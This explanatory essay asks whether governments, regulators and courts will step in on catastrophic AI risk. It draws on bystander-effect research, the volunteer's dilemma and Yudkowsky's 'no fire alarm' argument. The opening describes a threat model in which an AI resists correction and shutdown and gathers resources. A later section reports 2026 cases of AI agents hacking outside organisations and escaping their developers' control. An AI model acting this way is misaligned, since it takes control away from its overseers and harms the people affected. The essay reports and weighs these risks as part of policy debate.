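# Will an outside authority step in on AI risk, and what follows if none does?

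## The question and what would count as an answer

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will do harm on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war, or cause human extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that supporters and critics of the idea use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely. The paper uses "existential" only for extinction. "Catastrophic" is broader and includes disasters that most people would survive.

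Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to such an outcome. In one, people use AI to do the damage, by accident or on purpose. Researchers have shown, for example, that a system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. In the other, the AI system itself pursues goals that conflict with human interests. The argument is that it is hard to specify exactly what one wants from a machine, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and to keep running, since it can achieve nothing once switched off. The system may therefore resist people who try to correct it. If it has also improved itself into a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, those people would probably lose. This is usually called loss of control, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals,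 describes as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control.

Estimates of the danger differ widely. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who quotes that figure in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), calls such scenarios fantasies.

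Many people who take the danger seriously expect somebody to deal with it, and their reasons are sensible. Governments already license medicines and ground unsafe aircraft, and the officials who run them would die in an extinction like everybody else. Benjamin Congdon, in a blog post about the state of the debate at the end of 2025, counts this expectation among people's psychological defences against AI risk. He calls it "There Are Adults in the Room", the belief that cooler heads will prevail because someone will always be in control of the AI and no one wants doom. He replies that people regularly hand control to automation because it is convenient or because their competitors do.

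Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky report that policymakers in Washington often think the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix the problem. Their account appears in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each group expects the other to handle the risk. Either might be right, but if both are waiting, neither is doing the work the other is counting on.

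### Who could step in

An outside authority is a government, court, treaty body or other institution that has the power to stop or change AI development and is outside the group at risk or working on the problem. Extinction would put everyone at risk, so for the worst outcomes, the authority only has to be outside the companies that build AI.

National governments have the widest set of tools. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan review the American ones in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). The US government already restricts exports of advanced chips and has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. It could also require a licence for each new model, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry.

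Among regulators, the European Union's AI Office has the most explicit powers over developers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Gao Ya (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

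Courts can restrain a developer, but they can also restrain a government that tries to do so. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that court rulings helped undo the restrictions the United States placed on encryption software in the 1990s.

International bodies have mostly had the power to inform. The nations that met at the Bletchley AI summit in 2023 commissioned a regular scientific review, whose latest edition is Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each named an adviser. The report summarizes the evidence for governments but cannot require anyone to act.

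A company's board could also stop a project by refusing to approve it, and a supplier of chips or computing could stop one by refusing to sell. Neither fits the definition of an external authority well, because a board is part of the company and a supplier makes money from the sales it would have to refuse. Suppliers matter more as a way for governments to intervene, since export controls restrict whom chipmakers can sell to.

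### Four levels of response

"Stepping in" can mean anything from a speech to a recall. The political responses to AI risk fall on a scale of four levels:

1. Attention: officials discuss the problem or set up a body to look at it. In October 2026 President Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" without saying what powers it would have, as The News International reported in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). (The White House has used "super intelligence" for AI in general since September 2026.)
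2. Voluntary commitments: developers make promises that no law obliges them to keep. Six AI firms signed an accord with Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
3. Binding rules: the law requires something of developers and sets a penalty. The EU's AI Act is an example.
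4. Enforcement that changes what a developer does: an authority uses its power, and a company alters or withdraws a model as a result. A recall would qualify. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a European Commission spokesman saying in September 2026 that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

Real events do not always fit one level. The September accord had a president's name on it, but its terms put it at level 2. Basu (2026) summarizes them in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the White House was also considering whether to turn the accord into regulation, which would move it to level 3.

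The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is harder to draw. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, though Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. An investigation uses binding power, but it reaches level 4 only when a developer trains, tests or releases a model differently because of it.

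The scale measures only force, not timing or good sense. A recall after a disaster is still level 4, and an early voluntary arrangement can do some good. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most drastic measures, think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare for new capabilities.

### A forecast and a decision

Whether anyone with power will step in soon enough and competently enough to matter is a question about how institutions will behave. The evidence comes from how they responded to earlier alarms: what level of action they reached, how long they took, and whether the measure addressed the danger. What a particular person should do is a separate question, but people often confuse the two and treat "someone will act" as if it meant "my acting is useless".

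Suppose a man collapses in the street and an ambulance is certain to arrive in ten minutes. A passer-by who knows how to do chest compressions still has good reason to start them, because the man may die before the ambulance arrives.

A forecast alone can't settle whether a person should act, because the value of acting depends on how much it changes the chance of a good outcome. Let *p* be that chance if the person does nothing, and *q* the chance if the person acts. The act is worth *q* − *p* multiplied by what is at stake, minus the value of whatever the person gives up to act. If a million lives are at stake and the act raises the chance from 90 to 91 percent, the expected gain is 10,000 lives. If the chance is 10 percent and the act leaves it there, the expected gain is zero. The forecast still matters, because an act can raise the chance by at most 1 − *p*, which is small when success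 is nearly assured. But "someone will act" is a much weaker claim than "success is nearly assured", and the forecast may hold only if many people don't rely on it.

Expecting a rescue can also change how people behave. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less obliged to act because others could act too. Pluralistic ignorance means that each person takes the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Psychologists have studied both in experiments on bystanders. Moral hazard means that people take less care because they expect someone else to bear the loss.

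### Four positions

Some people forecast that institutions will respond by default. They expect that as a danger becomes plain, voters and officials will want protection from it and get it. Soares and Yudkowsky attribute a version of this view to Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. The researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar forecast in 2023.

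Soares and Yudkowsky think that institutions are likely to fail or to act too late. They argue that decision-makers often do not react properly until after a disaster, and that officials may never understand the problem.

A third group expects institutions to respond if somebody pushes them. On this view, the outcome depends on campaigners, employees and voters, and perhaps on a warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming AI event short of catastrophe. People disagree about how much difference such events make.

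The fourth position is that the risk is too small or too speculative to need a rescue. It deserves more space here because, if it is correct, the other three are about how to meet a need that does not exist.

### The case that no rescue is needed

One version of the case denies that extinction is a realistic prospect. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that species have wiped out others by competing for resources, by hunting, or by altering the climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to AI as it stands, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials, and a system that killed them would destroy itself. To do without people, it would need an economy automated from the mine to the data centre, and each major step towards one would be a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and intervene.

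Richards and colleagues also object to the argument for making extinction risk a global priority. If extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh every other concern, as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God. Nobody sets priorities like that in practice. An asteroid could end humanity, but governments spend little on preventing a strike because the odds are low. Laws, research money and attention are limited, so making extinction risk a global priority would take some of them from work on surveillance, disinformation or the effects of AI on jobs.

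Marcus argues that even if a superintelligent machine had a hostile motive, somebody would still have to explain how it would kill every human being, and he has never seen a sophisticated explanation. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that the public has let the AI industry set the terms of the debate because it assumes that the people who make the technology must know best. That is a fair reason to distrust those people's confidence, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

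Marcus adds that talk of doom has made the leading companies richer, because investors put in more money each time they hear it. Swoboda and colleagues examined a similar claim and found no evidence that warnings of extinction caused the rise in funding for generative AI, which grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the warnings.

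The other version of the case accepts that AI brings serious risks but denies that they require extraordinary intervention. Its best-known defenders are Kapoor and Narayanan, who proposed in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI should be seen as a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Their 2026 essay gives three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens those not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. They say that the more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

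Their main argument against such measures is practical. Controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. Restricting access therefore delays the spread of a capability by only a few months. A longer delay would require licensing models and restricting open ones, and demands for further controls would follow as the technology advanced.

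Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend the effort on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, laboratories can screen orders for synthetic biology, and hospitals and power grids can get help finding their own security flaws. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws surpassed human experts years ago, were free for anyone to use, and in the end mainly strengthened defence. They admit that the early internet went through a painful period when teenagers could bring down major websites.

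There are good replies to both versions. A checkpoint helps only if somebody with power is watching it and willing to act, so Richards and colleagues' argument implicitly relies on the kind of response whose likelihood is in dispute. Resilience works better against misuse than against loss of control, since a hospital can recover from a cyberattack but it is unclear what recovery from a hostile superintelligence would involve. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects several of the underlying claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that developers can keep it safe through outside controls without also getting its goals right.

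Kapoor and Narayanan have shifted their position somewhat. After AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their developers' control in 2026, they wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. They still think the events support their view that danger grows gradually, because the misbehaviour was discovered while the agents were far from able to do serious harm. But they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do, and they credit the AI safety community with keeping pressure on those companies.

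Kapoor and Narayanan's position leaves much for government to do, because resilience requires legislation, money, and agencies that work together. They concede that the US federal government is not known for being good at any of this.

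## The smoke-filled room: experiments on bystanders

The bystander effect is the finding that a person is less likely to act in an emergency when others are present. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley established it through experiments in New York in the 1960s. Two of these, published in 1968, point to different causes. In one, people could see each other but weren't sure anything was wrong. In the other, something was obviously wrong, but nobody could tell what the others were doing about it.

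### Smoke in a waiting room

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. Smoke then began to come through a vent in the wall, and it kept coming until it irritated the students' eyes and made them cough. Some students were alone, some sat in groups of three in which nobody knew the smoke was staged, and some sat with two actors told to ignore it.

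Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When three real students sat together, someone reported it in only 38 percent of the groups. Of the students who sat with the two actors, 10 percent reported it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later used the experiment in an argument about AI, gives these figures in *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences.

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, at least one would have reported it in 98 percent of the groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone did so in only three of the eight groups, or 38 percent. With so few groups that figure is rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Only one of the 24 students in these groups reported the smoke within the first four minutes.

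Students on their own usually noticed the smoke within about five seconds, while those in groups took up to 20. Latané and Darley thought this was because people politely avoid looking around a room full of strangers. But a delay of a few seconds can't explain why most groups stayed to the end. The students who stayed had noticed the smoke and found a harmless explanation for it, such as a leak in the air conditioning, and none of them suggested a fire.

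This is pluralistic ignorance. Each student looks at the others to find out what the smoke means, while trying not to look alarmed, and sees two calm faces. The actors' calm was the only difference between their room and the room with a single student, which shows how strong this influence is. The groups of three real students show that it can happen without actors.

The experiment doesn't rule out other causes. A student in a group might have left the reporting to someone else, or worried about looking silly. The students' own explanations count against the first possibility, because a person who leaves a fire for others to report still believes there is a fire. Indifference to other people's suffering doesn't explain the result either, since the smoke threatened the students themselves.

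### A seizure over the intercom

In the other experiment, reported in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) told students at New York University that they would be discussing the personal problems of college life. Each student sat in a separate room and talked over an intercom, supposedly to protect everyone's anonymity. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter promised not to listen. In fact, each session had only one real student, and the other voices came from a tape.

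One of the voices mentioned, with some embarrassment, that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and went quiet. The real student could get help by leaving the room and finding an assistant at the end of the corridor. Darley and Latané varied how many other people the student believed were listening.

| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students who reported the seizure before the voice cut off | Average time to report |
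|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every student who believed they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure. Only 62 percent of those who thought four others were listening did, and nobody who waited three minutes went for help after that.

Pluralistic ignorance can't explain these numbers, because the students couldn't see whether the others looked calm. The conditions differed only in how many other people the students thought could help. Darley and Latané attributed the drop to diffusion of responsibility. Five listeners share both the duty to help and the blame for doing nothing, and each can suppose that somebody else has already gone to help.

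The students who stayed in their rooms were worried about the man. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and sweaty palms, and asked whether the man was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still deciding whether to help. Personality tests, including measures of alienation and social responsibility, did not predict who would help.

Students in the larger groups said they knew others were listening but that this hadn't affected what they did, while the table shows that it had a large effect. People may therefore leave a problem to others without knowing it, so asking them whether they are relying on someone else is a poor way to find out.

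### What happened to Kitty Genovese

Darley and Latané opened their account of the seizure experiment with the murder of Kitty Genovese, a young woman stabbed in New York in 1964. They repeated as fact a front-page *New York Times* story, published two weeks after the murder, which reported that 38 law-abiding citizens had watched for more than half an hour as a man attacked her three times, and that none of them phoned the police during the assault.

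Much of it was wrong, as the newspaper acknowledged in its 2016 obituary of the killer. The obituary, in the Bend Bulletin's *His killing of Genovese shocked the nation* (2016), says the old article "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived". A longer extract in The Daily Howler's *Pathology watch* (2016) adds that there were two attacks, nobody saw the whole crime, and two people did call the police. A 70-year-old woman went out and held Genovese in her arms until the police came.

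The layout of the buildings alone makes the original story impossible. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Kitty Genovese, Revised*, perhaps seven people saw any part of an attack. After the first stabbing, Genovese stumbled round to the back of a building and into a foyer, where hardly anyone could see or hear her, and the killer found her there. Manning, Levine and Collins's *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping* found no evidence in archive material that there were 38 witnesses, that they watched the murder or that they did nothing.

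The legend still spread in psychology. According to a McGill University article about the myth, Manning and colleagues looked at the ten most popular undergraduate textbooks and found that all ten included the story and the claim that nobody had intervened.

Some neighbours did ignore cries for help, perhaps because, as the obituary reports, many thought they were hearing drunks or a lovers' quarrel. That makes the real case more like the smoke experiment than the seizure experiment, since people settled on a harmless explanation for what they heard. The correction removes the best-known example of a whole crowd doing nothing, but it doesn't undermine either experiment, because neither used the murder as data. Manning and colleagues also separate the story from the research, which they consider robust.

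### How large the effect is

*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from bystander experiments with more than 7,700 participants in total. Overall, helping was about a third of a standard deviation lower when others were present (*g* = −0.35). If half of all people would help when alone, an effect of this size means that roughly 35 percent would help with others present. This drop is much smaller than the one in the seizure experiment.

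The effect also varies widely between situations. Fischer and colleagues found that it was weaker when the situation looked dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when helping carried a physical risk rather than, say, a social one. In some dangerous emergencies, the presence of others did not reduce helping.

They offer two reasons. People recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt, and their alarm pushes them to act, so there is less room for pluralistic ignorance. Other bystanders can also help in a fight, so somebody who would hesitate to take on an attacker alone may do it with three people behind them. The presence of others reduced helping less when they were real bystanders free to react than when they were actors who had to stay passive, as in one version of the smoke experiment.

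*The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes an earlier experiment in which Fischer tested the effect of danger directly. The 86 participants thought they were watching a live video of strangers flirting in the next room. In the last clip, the man became abusive and then violent towards the woman. For some participants he was small and skinny, and for others he was huge. Half the participants watched alone, and half sat next to a research assistant who shrugged and mentioned not wanting to get involved.

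With the skinny man, 50 percent of those who were alone went to help, against 6 percent of those who sat with the assistant. With the huge man, the figures were 44 and 40 percent. There were only about 20 people in each condition, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the assistant's same shrug reduced helping far more with the skinny man than with the huge one.

### Each person helps less, but somebody helps

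A victim cares whether anybody helps, not how likely any particular bystander is to help. Darley and Latané gave the formula that connects each bystander's chance of helping to the victim's chance of being helped. If each of *n* people helps with probability *P*, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ.

In the seizure experiment, 85 percent of the students who believed they were the only listener went for help before the voice cut off, compared with 31 percent of those who believed there were five listeners in all. If five such people had really been listening and had acted independently, at least one would have gone for help in 1 − 0.69⁵ of cases, or 84 percent. The same calculation for two listeners gives 86 percent. The victim's chance of getting help would therefore have hardly changed, even though each person's chance of helping fell by almost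 two thirds.

Help did come more slowly from a group. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, a single listener would have gone for help about half the time, while no one in a group of five would have gone yet. That delay could be fatal for someone who has stopped breathing. The formula also assumes that one helper is enough. If the task had needed two people, at least two of the five listeners would have helped only 49 percent of the time.

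Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, re-examined a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida of more than 50 bystander studies. They had concluded that a victim generally stood a better chance of getting help with one witness than with several. Stalder found that when averaging results from studies in which bystanders could not see or talk to each other, Latané and Nida had added up 24 figures but divided by 23. After the correction, groups helped in 89 percent of cases and single bystanders in 82 percent.

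Victims were more likely to get help from larger groups when the bystanders were separated, but group size made no clear difference when bystanders could see or talk to each other. In both kinds of study, each individual was less likely to help in a larger group. Most of the studies of separated bystanders had only one real participant at a time, so Stalder's group figures come largely from the formula above. But two later studies of online requests for help used real groups and found the same result.

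This partly contradicts Yudkowsky's essay, which describes larger groups as less likely to act, both as a whole and as individuals. That is true of the smoke experiment, where people sat in the same room and misled each other, but not in general. Stalder suggests that diffusion of responsibility may be too weak by itself to cancel out the advantage of numbers, and that people must see others doing nothing for that advantage to disappear.

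The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from security cameras. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. Camera operators had recorded every conflict they noticed, so the sample was not limited to cases that reached the police. In 91 percent of the conflicts, at least one bystander did something to calm things down or help a victim. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that someone would intervene by 1.1. The rate of intervention did not differ measurably between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe.

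On average, 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four of them intervened, but the victim still got some help in nine conflicts out of ten.

The 91 percent figure depends on a broad definition of help. Even a calming gesture with open hands counted. But the recordings had no sound, so Philpot and colleagues must also have missed people who helped by speaking. Earlier researchers, using police files or observation in bars, had found rates from 11 to 74 percent. The cameras also covered city centres with many bars, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. Since nobody assigned the crowds at random, busy streets may differ from quiet ones in other ways that affect helping.

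Philpot and colleagues counted attempts to help, which can fail. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* examines one that did. People on the street pleaded with the police officers who were holding Floyd down in Minneapolis in 2020, but he died anyway. The officers committing the violence were also the people with the authority to stop it, so more bystanders would not necessarily have helped.

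### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed with a simple game, the volunteer's dilemma, that even perfectly rational people would leave a problem to others. In the game, everyone benefits if one player makes a sacrifice, so each hopes that someone else will make it.

Suppose *N* people each receive a benefit *U* if at least one of them acts. Anyone who acts loses *K*, which is smaller than *U*. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. A person alone would always act, because *U* − *K* is greater than zero. With more people, ideally exactly one would act, but nothing in the game determines which one. If the players are in the same position and can't communicate, the natural solution is for each to act with some probability.

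Let *q* be the probability that a given person does not act. Someone who acts gets *U* − *K* for certain. Someone who waits gets *U* unless all the *N* − 1 others wait too, which happens with probability *q*ᴺ⁻¹, so waiting is worth *U*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹) on average. If acting were worth more than waiting, everyone would act, and then each person would do better to wait. If waiting were worth more, nobody would act, and then each person would do better to act. The situation is stable only when the two are worth the same:

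*U* − *K* = *U*(1 − *q*ᴺ⁻¹)

This simplifies to *q*ᴺ⁻¹ = *K*/*U*, so each person abstains with probability

*q* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

Nobody acts when all *N* people abstain, which has probability

*q*ᴺ = (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

If acting costs a fifth of what it brings each person, *K*/*U* is 0.2, and the results are as follows.

| People | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts |
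|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

In a larger group, each person acts less often, and the group as a whole also fails more often, even though it has more potential volunteers. This happens because each person waits just often enough to keep the others indifferent between acting and waiting. For any one person, the chance that all the others will do nothing is therefore 20 percent, whether there is one other person or 99. The group fails only if that person does nothing too, so its chance of failing rises towards 20 percent as each person becomes almost certain to wait.

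How much a person loses by acting matters more than the size of the crowd. If the loss is only a hundredth of the benefit, a group of ten fails to act less than 1 percent of the time, and the figure stays below 1 percent however large the crowd. The game also covers only acts that do good. When an act may do harm, a larger group brings the opposite danger that somebody will act who shouldn't, which is known as the unilateralist's curse.

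Laboratory experiments support half of the prediction. Individuals hold back more as the group grows, both in Stalder's data and in an experiment described in PsyPost's *Gratitude makes people more helpful but it doesn't overcome the bystander effect*, where participants could give away points to help others. But larger groups as a whole don't fail more often, contrary to the game's prediction. In the studies Stalder analysed where bystanders were separated, the situation closest to that of Diekmann's players, someone helped in 80 percent of cases with one bystander, 87 percent with two, 91 percent with three and 93 percent with five.

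Those experiments test only the direction of the prediction, not the exact formula, since nobody knows what *K* and *U* were for a student listening to a seizure. But the predicted direction is wrong, because people leave things to others less than self-interested players would. Stalder suggests that knowing others are present reminds people of the social norm of helping, though he calls this speculative.

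### Fear of embarrassment

In the volunteer's dilemma, other people matter because they make a person's help less necessary, but they may also matter because they are watching. Darley and Latané thought that even the students alone in their rooms were afraid of making fools of themselves by overreacting. *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects* (Ng and Clifton, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which this fear is enough to produce the whole bystander effect.

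Their example is a passenger on a crowded bus who wonders whether to offer a seat to someone who may or may not be pregnant. If everyone approves, the passenger gains some pride, *B*. If anyone disapproves, the passenger suffers embarrassment, *H*. Staying seated is worth zero. Let *r* be the chance that any one person will show disapproval, and *N* the number of people who might, including the one who may want the seat. The chance that at least one of them disapproves is then

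*s* = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ

and the value of offering the seat is *B*(1 − *s*) − *Hs*.

Ng and Clifton take the relation between *H* and *B* from prospect theory, a theory of how people make risky choices. One of its main findings is that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by a factor of about 1.5 to 2.5 for the average person in studies with money. If embarrassment hurts twice as much as pride pleases, the passenger will stand up only when *s* is below one third. If *r* is 12 percent and there are three possible critics, *s* is 32 percent and the passenger offers the seat. A fourth critic raises *s* to 40 percent, and the passenger stays seated.

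In reality people differ in how much they mind embarrassment, so helping declines gradually as the crowd grows. In an extended version of the model, people also learn from the reactions they see, and Ng and Clifton assume they learn more from a frown than from a nod. Under that assumption, experience strengthens the bystander effect, because people who have seen someone frowned at for helping are less willing to help.

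The evidence for the model is thin so far. Ng and Clifton collected 42 studies, but most compare only two or three crowd sizes, too few to fit a curve, so they drew plausible curves by eye for three of the better datasets. The curves fit restaurant tips and donations to a relief fund, but not replies to e-mailed requests. Ng and Clifton describe this in their abstract as validating the model, which is too strong, and they say that many of the datasets are also consistent with diffusion of responsibility.

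Their best argument against diffusion of responsibility as the only explanation is that the presence of others also inhibits people when nobody needs help. For example, people are less inclined to take a free coupon from a limited supply when others are around, even though there is no responsibility to share.

How to get people to act depends on which explanation is right. If they hold back because they think someone else will act, it should help to tell them that nobody else will. If they are afraid of looking foolish, telling them this may not be enough, and seeing a respected person act first may work better.

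### What makes people more likely to act

Clear danger has the best evidence behind it, from both the meta-analysis and the experiment with the two violent men. Clarity matters here, and high stakes don't guarantee it. The psychologists Lance Shotland and Margret Straw staged a fight between a man and a woman. Bystanders intervened 65 percent of the time when the woman shouted "I don't know you", but 19 percent of the time when she shouted that she didn't know why she had ever married him. The violence was the same both times, but the second shout let people treat it as a private matter.

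First-aid courses often teach people to pick one person out of a crowd and give that person a task: "You in the red jacket, call an ambulance." The advice makes sense under most of the theories above. The person learns that this is an emergency and that acting won't look foolish, and again has the sole responsibility that led 85 percent of Darley and Latané's lone listeners to go for help promptly. In Diekmann's game, the instruction settles who should volunteer, which the players can't settle for themselves.

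Ng and Clifton note that the bystander effect shrinks or even reverses when the danger is clear and the witnesses know how to help. But *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* found that people were less willing to help when they identified someone competent among the other bystanders, whether the place was crowded or not. Deferring to an expert is reasonable if the expert is dealing with the problem, but a bystander often can't tell whether that is happening. Darley and Latané found no such deference when they told five students that the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in emergency wards. All five reported the seizure, although five people are too few to settle the matter.

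It also helps if bystanders know each other. Fischer and colleagues found a weaker bystander effect among people who were not strangers. Rutkowski and colleagues had some groups of students get to know each other before an apparent accident. Of all the groups, four students who had got acquainted were the quickest to help, and four strangers were the slowest. Yet Ng and Clifton cite a study in which acquaintances helped less than strangers when it was unclear whether anything was wrong, and more when it was obvious. Friends can persuade each other that there is no emergency just as effectively as they get each other to act once they agree that there is one.

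## The "no fire alarm" argument about AI

Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) applies the smoke experiment to AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. At the time, some people argued that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful work on its dangers. He took this to mean that they were waiting for a future event that would show it was time to start, and he argued that no such event would come.

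### What a fire alarm does

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is poor evidence of a fire. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence, yet people walk out when they hear an alarm and stay put when they see smoke. If people stayed because they doubted there was a fire, they would be more likely to stay for an alarm than for smoke. Alarms therefore seem to do something other than convince people that there is a fire.

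Yudkowsky's explanation is that an alarm creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People who hear an alarm know that the others hear it too and will understand why someone leaves, so nobody risks looking foolish. With smoke, the first person to leave has to rely on their own judgement in front of everyone else. He thinks people mistake this fear of embarrassment for uncertainty about the fire.

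He suggests a way to tell the two apart. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within a certain number of years and feels this is too uncertain to act on. That person can imagine that everyone on Earth gives the same estimate and agrees on what to do. If acting now feels much easier in that case, uncertainty about the date was not the real obstacle.

### Why no milestone would serve as an alarm

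To work as an alarm, an event in AI would have to convince everyone that AGI was near while there was still time to prepare. Yudkowsky doubts that any event will do this, partly because even inventors are surprised by how soon they succeed. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project are even less able to predict a breakthrough, because its timing depends on what the best-informed researchers know.

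Yudkowsky picked these cases because the forecasts failed, and he grants that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. The cases support his claim that a confident long forecast is weak evidence of when a technology will arrive. His argument doesn't depend on AGI being near, and the cases don't show that it is.

Milestones also tend to seem less significant once a machine reaches them. Some people had expected a computer to need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion, but Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly showed that a computer could play chess well without it. The first impressive feats are usually the ones whose difficulty people had overestimated, so a sceptic can always say, often correctly, that the task was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, revealed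 more because its methods were more general, but he admitted that nobody knew how many years of warning it gave.

Leading researchers had said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, when their work no longer felt difficult, or when a machine's conversation impressed them. Yudkowsky replies that by the time they know how to build AGI, or are impressed by a machine's conversation, it will be almost finished or already here. He adds that their work will never feel easy, because employers pay them to do whatever is still hard. By his estimate, one student could do in a week what the whole field had barely managed five years earlier, but by then the experts had moved on to harder problems.

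He also doubted that the people predicting a long wait for AGI had thought much about it. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One was confident that scores on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50 or 60 percent to 80 or 90. Within months, researchers had reached about 70 percent.

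Yudkowsky also cites a survey of researchers. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, but the figure was 121 years when the question was when machines could take over every occupation. He concludes that the researchers had no means of making these estimates. Readers of his essay pointed out a partial explanation for the gap. The group asked about occupations had first estimated dates for several specific jobs, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent.

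### The habit of saying "later"

Yudkowsky thinks waiting would be wrong even if AGI were certain to be decades away. He borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who prefers to wait should at least have a schedule of what to start and when. While raising money for his research institute, he noticed that people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later.

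His "law of continued failure" is harder to defend. It holds that an institution that has badly mishandled an obvious problem will also mishandle the next warning, because one competent enough to learn from the warning would not have made the first mistake. His example is a country that uses a nine-digit number as the password for people's bank accounts and credit applications, evidently the United States with its Social Security numbers. He doubts that it would fix this even after a hundred million of the numbers leaked. But one example can't establish a general law, and some institutions do improve after a disaster.

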